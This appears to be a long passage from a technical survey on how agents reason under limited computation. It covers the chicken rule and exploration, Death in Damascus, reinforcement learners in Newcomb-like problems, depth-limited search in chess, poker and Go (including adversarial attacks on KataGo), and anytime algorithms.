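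The chicken rule can also distort the estimates it is meant to protect. Suppose the $10 note is worth $10 unless the agent's system can prove that the agent will leave it, which makes it worthless. The system can't prove this, so the agent should take the note. Now suppose the agent had a proof that taking the note yields nothing. It would then take the note only because of the chicken rule, or because it had also proved a different payoff for the note. In both cases the system could prove that the agent leaves the note, so the note would be worthless. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, and it takes $5. Its estimate describes a situation where the chicken rule has been triggered, which never happens.

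### Forced exploration

An agent that faces the same choice many times can correct its estimates by occasionally acting at random. Suppose the agent that believes the $10 note is worth nothing treats this belief as one past observation. If it tries the $10 note at random in 1% of rounds, the first try raises its average to $5 and the second to $6.67, so it switches to the $10 note after about 200 rounds. If it then takes the $5 note at random in 1% of rounds, it loses an average of 5 cents per round.

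Exploration also defeats the wealthy trader in the logical inductor. The agent sometimes takes $10, so the trader loses some of its bets and eventually runs out of money. The agent then learns to take $10 except when it explores.

Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a separate case and keep its false beliefs about ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, which resembles the chicken rule.

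An agent that is uncertain about its choice can still misjudge the options it rarely takes. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will almost certainly take a poor option and will take the best one only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. When it considers the best option, it assumes it has been damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the best option looks bad. *Musings on Exploration* points out that estimates for rare actions are also sensitive to small errors, because they involve dividing by a small probability. If an action has a probability of 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the probability that the action and a payoff occur together becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimated probability of the payoff given the action.

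Random actions can also be dangerous. An agent that makes a thousand decisions a day and explores in 1% of them takes about ten random actions daily, any of which could be disastrous.

Another objection is that an experiment shows what happens when an agent acts unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when others expect the action. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard. An employer who can judge character perfectly won't hire a habitual thief but may fail to foresee a single random theft. Stealing once as an experiment therefore makes theft look profitable, although an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

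*Two Major Obstacles* applies this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent starts out cooperating with an opponent that tries to predict and copy its moves. The agent sometimes defects at random, and because the opponent can't predict these defections, each one earns the agent 3 instead of 2. The agent therefore learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, which leaves both worse off than if they had kept cooperating. The agent never connects the opponent's change with its own, because its move has no effect on the prediction within a round.

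Exploration can also make a good action look bad. In Troll Bridge, described in the previous section, the troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses as an experiment, so the agent can't learn from its experiments what would happen in an ordinary crossing. *Troll Bridge* also describes a version with proofs, in which the agent makes a similar mistake without exploring. It refuses to cross because it reasons circularly that crossing would be a sign of its own insanity.

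### Death in Damascus

An agent that can't experiment may still revise its estimates by thinking about what it is likely to do. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example, Death in Damascus, in the 1970s. A traveller in Damascus can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the traveller will be, and the traveller dies if they meet.

Let p be the traveller's credence, or degree of belief, that they will go to Aleppo, and suppose Death waits there with probability p and in Damascus otherwise. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − p) and staying in Damascus is worth 10p. The city the traveller thinks they are more likely to choose therefore looks worse, which is Aleppo if p is above 1/2 and Damascus if p is below 1/2.

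Suppose the traveller starts at p = 0.9 and, in each round of thought, becomes certain of going to the city that looks better. Damascus looks better at first, so p falls to 0. Then Aleppo looks better, so p rises to 1, and the traveller keeps switching. As in Chicken, their choice depends on the round in which they have to stop.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a more gradual process, in which an agent shifts its credence towards the option that currently looks better. A simple version replaces p in each round with:

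p + η(1 − 2p)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. Each round multiplies the difference between the credence p and 1/2 by 1 − 2η, so p approaches 1/2 if η is between 0 and 1.

| Round | Jump to the better city | η = 0.25 | η = 0.75 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.9 |

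With η = 0.25, a traveller who stops after three rounds keeps one-eighth of the original bias. How much this matters depends on how they turn the credence into an action. If they go to Aleppo with probability p, they survive with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at the start, 42% after one round and 49.5% after three. The maximum is 50%, so stopping after three rounds does little harm in this case.

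But if the traveller goes to the city that looks better when time runs out, more deliberation doesn't help. With η = 0.25, p gets very close to 1/2 but stays above it however many rounds they complete, so they always choose Damascus. If Death knows the starting credence and the method, he can wait there every time.

### Acting before deliberation settles

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have both defended versions of causal decision theory in which deliberation should reach an equilibrium, a state where the agent has no reason to change its credences. The traveller reaches it at p = 1/2, where both cities are worth 5. Joyce argues that an agent should take into account all the relevant evidence it can get without giving anything up, and its current leaning is evidence about where Death is. A traveller who stops at p = 0.7 and stays in Damascus is relying on an estimate they know would change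 with another moment's thought.

The opposing view is that an agent may do what looks best according to its beliefs at the time it acts. If the traveller's deadline arrives when p = 0.7, staying in Damascus is the best choice on those beliefs, and no further deliberation is possible. Joyce's requirement is most convincing when the traveller can keep deliberating without losing anything. If there is a deadline, or if thinking uses up something valuable, a theory that applies only at equilibrium gives the traveller no guidance when they most need it.

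Reaching equilibrium doesn't settle the choice either. Both cities are then equally good, so the traveller has to pick one arbitrarily. As soon as they notice which one they have picked, the other looks better again. Soares and Fallenstein think that letting agents reconsider is a largely unsatisfactory way to repair causal decision theory.

Other people may also be able to profit from an agent that follows causal decision theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which following the theory loses money on average. They then extend it to a Dutch book, a series of choices that together guarantee a loss.

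### Learners whose rewards depend on their policy

A reinforcement learner reaches its estimates by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the problems it considers, the reward depends on both the learner's policy and the action it takes.

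Self-driving cars are one example. If a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, it may have fewer accidents on those days without taking much longer to travel, because other drivers don't know which days those are. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are always careful, other drivers may cut in front of them. The experiment then underestimates how much time careful driving adds.

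Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it still takes is a best action given how the environment responds to the policy. They assumed that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action that looks best. A ratifiable policy is a fixed point, and at least one exists whenever the rewards and the environment change smoothly with the policy. But such a policy may not be the best one, and the learner may never reach it.

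In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the learner's probability of taking only the opaque box.

| Chance of taking one box | Average for taking one box | Average for taking both | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Always taking one box is the best policy, but under any policy, taking both yields 5 more on average. A learner that keeps exploring discovers this advantage, so it can settle only on always taking both, which earns half as much as always taking one.

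If the learner stops exploring, it may settle on a wider range of policies, including always taking one box. It would then underestimate the value of taking both boxes and never correct the error, because it would never take both. This error would earn the learner 10 instead of 5.

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A common type of learner, called ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate but tries another with a small probability ε. It never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't settle on this policy. With ε = 0.01, Death nearly always guesses correctly, and the learner's average payoff is about 0.2 instead of 5.

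A softmax learner does better because it can randomize between actions. It chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and a "temperature" that falls over time controls how random its choices are. Bell and colleagues tested it on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo yields 5 instead of 0. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability q, Aleppo yields 10 − 5q on average and Damascus yields 10q. These are equal at q = 2/3, where the learner gets its highest possible average, 6.67.

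The temperature after n rounds was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. For each main value of α, the researchers ran 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds. They counted a trial as successful if the learner's estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5, since a learner that always goes there gets only 5. Learners reliably found the two-thirds mix if the temperature fell slowly enough. If it falls too fast, a learner can stop trying Damascus while its estimate for that city is still too low.

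Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. When a softmax learner gets close to this mix, its updates tend to push it away, and Bell and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, it never settles.

Bell and colleagues suspect that the same is true of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win yields 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner. Always playing rock would draw every time and average 0, while mixing evenly averages −3. But if the learner mostly plays rock, paper starts to look better, and once it mostly plays paper, scissors starts to look better. In five runs with ε = 0.01, the learners kept cycling through the actions, and each cycle took longer than the last.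 They haven't proved that the cycling continues forever.

### Valuing whole policies

One way to avoid these failures is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In the Newcomb example, a learner that followed each policy long enough for the predictor to respond would find that always taking one box averages 10 and always taking both averages 5. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict a policy's value, but note that nobody yet knows how practical they would be for such problems.

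Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares whole policies. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, which lets it consider several models possible without assigning them probabilities. It judges each policy by the worst result that any of those models predicts.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may contain $10 and the transparent box contains $1. Switching from always taking both boxes to always taking one raises the predictor's chance of filling the opaque box by 2a − 1, where a is its accuracy. Taking one box is therefore better when 10(2a − 1) exceeds 1, or when the accuracy is above 55%. The agent chose the best policy on both sides of this threshold and in both versions of Death in Damascus. The tests show that comparing policies leads to the right choice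 when the agent understands the problem. They don't show that an agent could learn how its policy affects its rewards, because the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

Judging options by their worst case also brings back the problem of low estimates that never improve. Aryal and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the player also sometimes loses 1,000 on the better machine. The rewards didn't depend on the agent's policy. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to whether it was in a risky world, while a standard Bayesian agent started with a 1% probability that it was.

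| Worlds in the test | Median loss of the infra-Bayesian agent | Median loss of the Bayesian agent that assumed 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | 39.6 | 0.4 |

The losses are relative to the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in. The pessimistic agent avoided nearly all the damage when most worlds were risky, but when most were safe, it lost about a hundred times as much as the Bayesian agent because it kept avoiding the better machine.

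## Truncated game search and the values put at its edge

A chess program has to evaluate far more positions than will occur in the game. It can't follow every line to the end, so it uses depth-limited search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, estimates the value of each position at the edge, and works backwards. At its own turns the program picks the move with the highest value to itself, and at the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent picks the move with the lowest.

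Suppose the program searches its own move and one reply, and counts material in pawns. After move A, the opponent can reach positions scored at +3 or −2. After move B, the opponent can reach +1 or 0. The opponent's best replies give −2 for A and 0 for B, so the program plays B.

The program has used the same evaluation for both players. If this opponent misjudges the position and would have replied to A with the move worth +3, the program has missed a chance. An error in the program's own evaluation is more dangerous, because the program applies the same error to the opponent's choices and so never predicts that the opponent will exploit it. The evaluation therefore also serves as a fallback prediction of the opponent, much like the one at the bottom of a nested model.

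### The horizon effect

A program that searches to a fixed depth can score a delayed loss as an avoided one. Hans Berliner, who wrote chess programs, described this "horizon effect" in the 1970s.

Suppose the program's bishop, worth 3 pawns, is trapped, and the opponent will take it next move. The program can also push a pawn that attacks the opponent's queen, which forces the opponent to take the pawn instead. A search of two moves (the program's own and the reply) scores doing nothing at −3 and pushing the pawn at −1, so the program pushes the pawn. On its next turn the bishop is still trapped, and it pushes a second pawn for the same reason. Then it runs out of pawns to push and loses the bishop anyway, for a total of −5 instead of −3.

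A four-move search still fails because it includes both pawn sacrifices but not the loss of the bishop that follows. The program compares −3 for losing the bishop now with −2 for losing two pawns, so it starts pushing pawns. A six-move search includes the later loss of the bishop and scores the pawn line at −5, so the program accepts losing the bishop now. The depth needed grows with the number of delaying moves available.

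The effect occurs when a player can delay an unavoidable loss past the cutoff by giving up something worth less, and the evaluation doesn't register the threat. A related error occurs when the last move in the search is a capture. If a queen takes a defended pawn on that move, the capture seems to gain 1 point, but the recapture would make it a net loss of 8. The usual remedy is to search further wherever captures are still pending, which corrects this error but doesn't catch slower threats.

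The program can also mispredict itself. Kroer and Sandholm (2020), in *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, use the term "hypothetical play" for the moves that a player with limited lookahead plans for its own later turns. By then the player can see further into the game, and it may abandon the plan that justified its first move.

### When deeper search makes choices worse

In some simple game models, searching deeper makes decisions worse on average. Dana Nau and Judea Pearl analysed this effect, known as search pathology, in the early 1980s.

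Suppose every position offers two moves and is either a win or a loss for the player whose turn it is. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent. If 61.8% of the positions at the edge are wins, scattered at random, then 61.8% of the positions at every level above are also wins, because 1 − 0.618² = 0.618.

If the evaluation misjudges 1% of the edge positions at random, the search one level up misjudges 1.99% of lost positions (1 − 0.99²), because it has to judge both of the following positions correctly to recognise a loss. It misses the win in only about 0.76% of won positions, nearly all of them among the roughly 76% that have only one winning move. Across all positions, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, and it keeps rising with depth.

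| Levels searched | Positions misjudged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 3.4% |
| 8 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.5% |

In this model, a program would do better to directly evaluate the positions after its own moves than to search ten levels beyond them.

The result depends on two assumptions. One is that neighbouring positions are independent of each other. In real games they tend to be alike, and so do an evaluation's mistakes about them. If the evaluation misjudges both positions in a pair or neither, the error rate one level up stays at 1% for lost positions and falls to 0.24% for won ones.

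The other assumption is that the evaluation is no more accurate deeper in the game. In practice, positions near the end are often easier to judge, and a checkmate needs no estimate. In the model, searching deeper neither helps nor hurts if the evaluation's error rate falls by about 19% with each level. Both assumptions fail to some degree in chess and Go, which is probably why deeper search usually helps there, though the improvement may not be worth the extra time.

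### Time-outs treated as endings

A program that learns its values by trial and error can introduce a different mistake at the edge. Programmers often stop each practice run after a fixed number of steps. If the program records the stop as a real ending, it assigns a value of zero to the position after the last step, even though the task would have continued.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step forever and counts each step's reward as worth 1% less than the one before. The value V of its situation satisfies V = 1 + 0.99V, so V is 100. If practice runs stop after 100 steps and the agent can't tell how many steps remain, one step in a hundred seems to lead to no further reward. On average, the agent then fits the equation V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V, which gives about 50, half the correct value.

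Each update shrinks the effect of the learner's initial guess, as the layers of reasoning did for two firms in Cournot competition, so the guess does not matter in the long run. The zero continues to affect the result because the learner uses it again at every time-out. Replacing the zero with the learner's current estimate restores the first equation and its solution of 100.

The bias pulls every value towards zero, so it also makes bad situations look better than they are. Suppose the agent instead loses 1 point per step but can leave for a one-time loss of 60 points. Staying forever is worth −100 points, so the agent should leave. A learner that treats time-outs as endings values staying at about −50, so it stays.

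Zero is the right value if the task really ends at the limit. In that case the agent needs to know how much time is left, because the same situation is worth less as time runs out. In the first example, it is worth only 9.6 points with ten steps left.

### Hidden information and a modified Rock-Paper-Scissors

In chess, the value of a position under best play doesn't depend on how the players reached it. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows with a small example that this is not true when players hide information from each other. The example is Rock-Paper-Scissors, except that if either player chooses Scissors, the winner gets 2 points and the loser loses 2. The table gives the first player's points.

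| | Opponent plays Rock | Opponent plays Paper | Opponent plays Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Against this mix, Rock earns −0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0 on average. Paper earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.2 = 0, and Scissors earns −2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.

The players can also move in turn, as long as the first keeps their choice secret. Suppose the first player's search stops before the opponent's move and uses the equilibrium values there. All three are zero, so every strategy looks equally good.

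| First player's strategy | Value according to the search | Average loss to the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always Rock | 0 | 1 |
| Always Paper | 0 | 2 |
| Always Scissors | 0 | 2 |
| Half Rock, half Paper | 0 | 0.5 |
| One-third each | 0 | 0.33 |
| 40% Rock, 40% Paper, 20% Scissors | 0 | 0 |

Only the last strategy is safe, and the search gives no reason to choose it. The edge values are correct if the opponent keeps to the equilibrium mix, but the opponent has no reason to do so once the first player departs from it. If the first player always plays Rock, the opponent can learn to play Paper, and the position after Rock is then worth −1. The value of a position at the edge therefore depends on how often the searcher's own strategy leads there. The three zeros are a fixed point because they are correct when the first player uses the equilibrium mix, but a searcher that starts from them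 may not end up playing that mix.

Kroer and Sandholm found in experiments that a player with limited lookahead often gets the full value of the game if it knows the equilibrium values. They also proved that this is not guaranteed in general.

They then asked how hard it is for an unlimited player to exploit a limited one whose evaluation it knows. A fast method finds the best plan if the limited player faces no hidden information, looks only one move ahead and breaks ties by a fixed rule or against the exploiter. Finding the best plan is NP-hard if the limited player looks two moves ahead, or even if it looks one move ahead but breaks ties in the exploiter's favour. These hardness results offer limited players little protection, because they concern the worst case and the best possible plan. An exploiter can still gain from a plan that is easy to find, such as always playing Paper against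 a player who always plays Rock.

### Letting the opponent choose at the edge

Brown and colleagues fix the search by letting the opponent choose, at the cutoff, one of several strategies for the rest of the game. That choice determines the values. The opponent must make the same choice in all positions it can't tell apart, so it can't respond to a secret move.

In the modified game, let r, p and s be the first player's probabilities of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Suppose the opponent can always continue with the equilibrium mix, which holds the first player to 0. Each further option then rules out some of the strategies that had looked equally good:

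- If the opponent can switch to Rock, the first player must have p ≥ 2s to avoid a loss.
- If it can switch to Paper, the first player must have 2s ≥ r.
- If it can switch to Scissors, the first player must have r ≥ p.

Together these conditions give r = p = 2s, which is the equilibrium. With only the first two conditions, the first player might still always play Paper and lose 2 points a game to Scissors. How well the repair works therefore depends on which continuations are included.

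One of the paper's methods for building the set starts with a single continuation, solves the truncated game, adds the opponent's best reply to the solution, and repeats. Here, the first solution might be to play Rock, so the method adds Paper. The second might be to play Paper, which adds Scissors, and the third might be to play Scissors, which adds Rock.

Brown and colleagues proved that the method finds part of an equilibrium under demanding conditions. The searcher must have played an equilibrium strategy so far, and must know how its equilibrium strategy for the rest of the game would perform against every deterministic strategy the opponent could use there. If the search starts partway through the game, the searcher must also know what the opponent could already expect at that point.

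Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that these conditions make the theorem hard to use. A player usually can't find the equilibrium for the end of a game without finding it for the beginning, and a player who had both wouldn't need to search. In practice, programs use a rough strategy for the whole game and only a handful of continuations. Together, these approximations could produce a highly exploitable strategy, although Kovařík and colleagues suspect that the errors more often cancel out.

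A strategy's exploitability is how much more a perfect opponent wins against it than against an equilibrium strategy. Brown and colleagues measured it in a shortened form of two-player poker, after an opponent made a bet that the program's advance plan didn't include. With one value per edge position, the search was more exploitable than treating the bet as one of the nearest planned sizes. With more values it was much less exploitable, and with 16 it came close to a program that had planned for the bet.

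They also built a full poker program, Modicum, which runs on a four-core processor, and played it against two earlier champions. The results are measured in thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand.

| Modicum's method | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advance plan only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per edge position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
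| Search with several values | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against the first opponent, even the flawed search did much better than no search. But neither opponent adapted during play, so these matches can't show how much an opponent that looked for weaknesses would have won.

### Values that depend on beliefs

The other repair, used by the poker program DeepStack in 2017, recomputes the edge values whenever the searcher's strategy changes. At each edge position, a neural network receives everything both players can see, together with the probability that each player would have reached the position with each possible private hand. It returns a value for every hand.

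In the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, if a searcher starts by playing each action a third of the time, the opponent's best reply is Rock. The edge values are then 0 for Rock, 1 for Paper and −2 for Scissors. If the searcher switched to Paper, the opponent's best reply would become Scissors and the values would change to 2, −2 and 0. The searcher would then switch to Rock and keep cycling, like the traveller in Death in Damascus. Programs avoid this with counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done and favours actions with high totals. The strategy may keep changing from round to round, but its average over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

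Kovařík and colleagues found that for this to succeed, the edge values must be right even in situations that a player would reach only by abandoning its current strategy. Otherwise the method can't tell whether the player would do better by changing strategy. The public information and both players' probabilities are enough to compute such values. Using less can fail, because the probability of one hidden situation can affect the value of another.

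The tests used three games. Leduc hold'em is a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. In Goofspiel, players bid cards from their hands for prizes, and in this version they learn only who won each round. Oshi-zumo is a contest of secret bids. When the edge values were all the same constant, exploitability was 0.2 in Leduc hold'em, 0.5 in Goofspiel and 0.7 in oshi-zumo. When well-trained networks supplied the edge values, it fell below 0.01 in all three games, about as low as when the whole game was solved for the same number of rounds.

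The researchers trained the networks on random strategies, so the low exploitability also shows that the networks generalized to probabilities unlike those in training. They generalized less well to unfamiliar public situations. When the researchers left one public situation out of the training data, errors stayed small in the two games with more such situations, but in Goofspiel, which had only nine, the errors were large enough to make the resulting strategy highly exploitable.

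The two repairs differ in how much computation they need. Brown and colleagues estimate that recomputing values for changing beliefs takes hundreds of network calls per edge position, while their own method takes one. Preparing DeepStack took over a million processor-core hours, and preparing Modicum took fewer than a thousand. But DeepStack's values don't depend on having a good strategy for the whole game beforehand. Kovařík and colleagues showed that both methods fit into one framework, in which Brown and colleagues' continuations are a restricted way of computing values from beliefs.

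### Starting a search in the middle of a game

A search that begins partway through a game also has an edge at the top, where it has to assume something about the moves already made. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, give an example in which player 2 secretly chooses between two versions of a guessing game and player 1 then picks heads or tails. In equilibrium, player 1 picks heads two-thirds of the time and loses 4/3 points on average. If player 1 starts its search after player 2's secret choice and treats the equilibrium probabilities of that choice as fixed, it appears to lose the same 4/3 with any probability of heads from one-third to three-quarters. But if player 1 picks heads only one-third of the time, player 2 can change its earlier choice and increase player 1's average loss to 5/3.

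The usual protection is to let the opponent choose between entering the part of the game that the program is searching and taking the payoff it would have received under the program's earlier plan. This pushes the program towards a strategy that doesn't reward the opponent for having played differently.

A searcher can also assume that its opponent knows too much. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček, Burch and Lisý, 2023) describes a game of Battleships in which the opponent has narrowed a player's last ship down to two possible positions. If the player searches only from the ship's true position, the search treats the opponent as knowing it too. In that search, the opponent always wins within two turns, while the player needs at least three, so every shot looks equally hopeless. The player has to include the false position in its search,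 even though it knows the ship isn't there.

Kubíček and colleagues added a search with these protections to programs that had learned to play without one. They trained ten networks and measured exploitability in Leduc hold'em and five-card Goofspiel. Searching was no more exploitable than following the network directly. In Goofspiel, looking two actions ahead for each player beat looking one ahead, and looking three ahead added little, although three actions is already more than half of a five-round game.

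Programs with search also outscored networks without it in direct matches. The gain was 0.84 points a game in Battleships on a 5 × 5 board but only 0.01 to 0.04 in larger versions of Goofspiel. In Goofspiel, the remaining game was usually too large to search, so the program relied on its network for most moves.

### Opponents who err beyond the cutoff

Safe edge values assume that the opponent plays perfectly after the cutoff. This protects the searcher but ignores mistakes the opponent will make later. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) use a tiny version of Battleships to show how much the searcher can lose as a result. Each player hides a one-square ship on a 2 × 2 board. The opponent, who shoots second, always leaves the top-left corner until last, so a player who hides there can win every game.

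The 2021 method by Milec and colleagues uses a model of the opponent up to the cutoff and assumes perfect play beyond it. The 2025 method keeps using the model beyond the cutoff. The table gives the average result, where 1 means the player always wins and 0.25 is the result if both sides play perfectly.

| Opponent's moves within the search | Perfect play assumed beyond the cutoff | Opponent model used beyond the cutoff |
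|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To guard against a wrong model, the 2025 method assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays perfectly. At the cutoff, the searcher and the perfect opponent each choose from a set of continuations. Milec and colleagues proved that if these sets contain every deterministic strategy worth considering, the method finds the best reply to this mixture. On a 5 × 5 board with two small ships, there could be about 10²⁵ such strategies, so practical versions use a few. With only two continuations in Leduc hold'em, the method couldn't recover an unexploitable strategy even when the researchers set p to favour safety.

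The gain depends on where the opponent makes mistakes. Against a Leduc player who only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second, using the model throughout raised average winnings from 1 to 2.3. Against a player who did the reverse, both methods won 5. Over 1,000 random opponents, the average rose only from 2.48 to 2.54. The experiments gave the program its opponent's strategy in advance, and learning that strategy during play would be harder.

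Looking further ahead isn't a reliable substitute. In the 2021 experiments, a search that assumed perfect play beyond the cutoff captured 74% of the possible gain against a random Leduc player when it looked one action ahead, 96% with three and 97% with five. But against some other opponents, it gained less when it looked further. Milec and colleagues explain that a deeper search may find an early mistake by the opponent and steer towards it, missing a much bigger mistake the opponent would have made elsewhere in the game. This resembles search pathology, but it can happen even if the edge values are exactly right for a perfect opponent.

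### Attacks on strong Go programs

Go has no hidden information, so each position has a definite value under perfect play, which a program estimates more or less accurately. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its search uses the same neural network to evaluate positions and to suggest moves for both sides. The search therefore models an opponent that plays and evaluates positions as KataGo does.

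*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacking programs that learned to exploit this. The attackers' search predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network, instead of assuming that KataGo played like the attacker. The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass when passing lost the game. After the researchers blocked this method, a second attacker found a more serious weakness. This attacker led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group before KataGo detected the danger.

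KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports how the improved versions did against new attackers. A visit is one step of the search, so the number of visits per move measures the search budget.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, passing trick blocked | No search | 100% |
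| 2022, passing trick blocked | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022, original | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

With 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players. With about 2,400 times as many visits, it still lost most of its games to the attacker. The two results come from slightly different versions, which were about equally strong in ordinary play. More search probably helped because some lines reached the capture, where KataGo no longer needed an estimate. In the other lines, it still relied on a network that misjudged the ring.

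Self-play could let such an error survive. If the network rates an endangered ring as safe, neither side attacks it, and training never corrects the mistake. The agent that never tried the $10 note kept its mistaken estimate in the same way.

But unfamiliar opponents can't be the whole explanation, because training on the attacks should then have solved the problem. Training did make KataGo harder to beat, although the fall from 65% to 56% in the last two rows doesn't measure the effect of the final round, since the attackers differ as well as the versions. Each time, though, the researchers adapted an earlier attacker and found another ring attack that worked. The one that beat the May 2024 version used a larger, more oblong ring. The network seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule for when a ring is in danger.

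## Deciding when to stop if others can predict it

In most of the cases so far, a programmer or the rules of a game set the cutoff. A planner can also set its own by weighing the benefits of more computing against the drawbacks. The standard theory of this choice works well for a planner acting alone. It can fail when someone else predicts how long the planner will compute, because the prediction may change the planner's reward.

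### The standard account

In 1988, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy used the term "anytime algorithm" for a method that always has some answer ready and improves it as time passes. A delivery planner, for example, can start with any route that visits every address and keep shortening it until the van has to leave. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to manage systems built from several such algorithms, for problems where computing the best answer is impossible or not worth the resources.

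To decide when to stop, the planner needs a performance profile, which gives the expected quality of its answer after each amount of time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, illustrate this with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is 8 seconds away, the planner should run only the 7-second procedure. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its average quality is 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives an average quality of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

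An agent can apply the same reasoning one step at a time by estimating the value of computation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed methods for estimating how a single computation is likely to change an agent's choice. The agent continues as long as the expected improvement in its choice exceeds what it loses by taking the step.

Suppose option A is worth 10 points, and option B is worth 4 or 14 with equal chance. Without checking B, the agent takes A, since B averages only 9. If it checks first, it takes B when B is worth 14 and A otherwise, which averages 12. Checking raises the average by 2 points but carries a 1-point penalty, so its net value is 1 point.

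Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, and can be harder than solving the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore judge whole programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine does better on average in the environments it may face. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best average result in tournament chess, counting games lost by running out of time. The designer does the optimising in advance, so the program doesn't have to calculate whether each step is worthwhile as it runs.

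### Paying an agent not to check

Now add a predictor that pays 3 points to any agent it expects to choose A without checking.

| | Takes A without checking | Checks first |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 10 | 11 |
| Accurate predictor | 13 | 11 |

With a perfect predictor, checking loses 2 points instead of gaining 1. If the predictor is right with probability q, an agent that doesn't check averages 10 + 3q points and one that checks averages 11 + 3(1 − q), so checking is still worse whenever q is above 2/3.

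An agent that estimates the value of computation just before it chooses will still check. By then the predictor has already either given the reward or withheld it, and checking adds 1 point in both cases, raising 10 to 11 or 13 to 14. This is the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, applied to a computation instead of an action.

The calculation fails because it assumes computing changes only the agent's own choice. Russell and Subramanian's model makes the same assumption. In their model, the next state of the world depends only on the current state and the agent's latest action, so computing affects the world only by changing what the agent does and when.

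### Quality, cost and looking one step ahead

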